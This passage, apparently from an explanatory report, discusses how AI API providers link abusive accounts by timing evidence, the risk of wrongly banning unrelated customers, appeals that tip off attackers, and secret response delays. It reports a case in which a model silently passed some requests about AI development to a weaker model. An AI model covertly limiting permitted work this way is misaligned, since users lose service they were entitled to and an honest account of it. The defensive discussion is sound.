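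Timing evidence creates a particular risk of guilt by association. A provider that banned the forty top-ranked accounts in Khilar's search for a shuffled pool would cut off about eleven unrelated customers. Those customers would also find it harder to defend themselves than someone accused over a message, because few people can explain why their requests tended to start just after a stranger's ended.

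A provider can make an appeal more meaningful by stating which accounts it believes are linked and letting the customer explain the connection. A company could show that it owns all the keys, and a reseller could identify its business. But this also helps attackers, who would learn which of their accounts the provider had found.

Hidden measures can provoke a backlash when users discover them. In June 2026, users learned from a safety document that Anthropic's Fable 5 model silently passed some requests about AI development to a weaker model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company apologised within days. It promised to show users each time this happened and to give a reason when it refused a request through its API. A secret delay of 150 milliseconds is a much smaller intervention, but it works only if the customer doesn't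 know which answers the provider has delayed. A provider could announce in its terms that it sometimes varies response times for security reasons, without revealing when or for whom.
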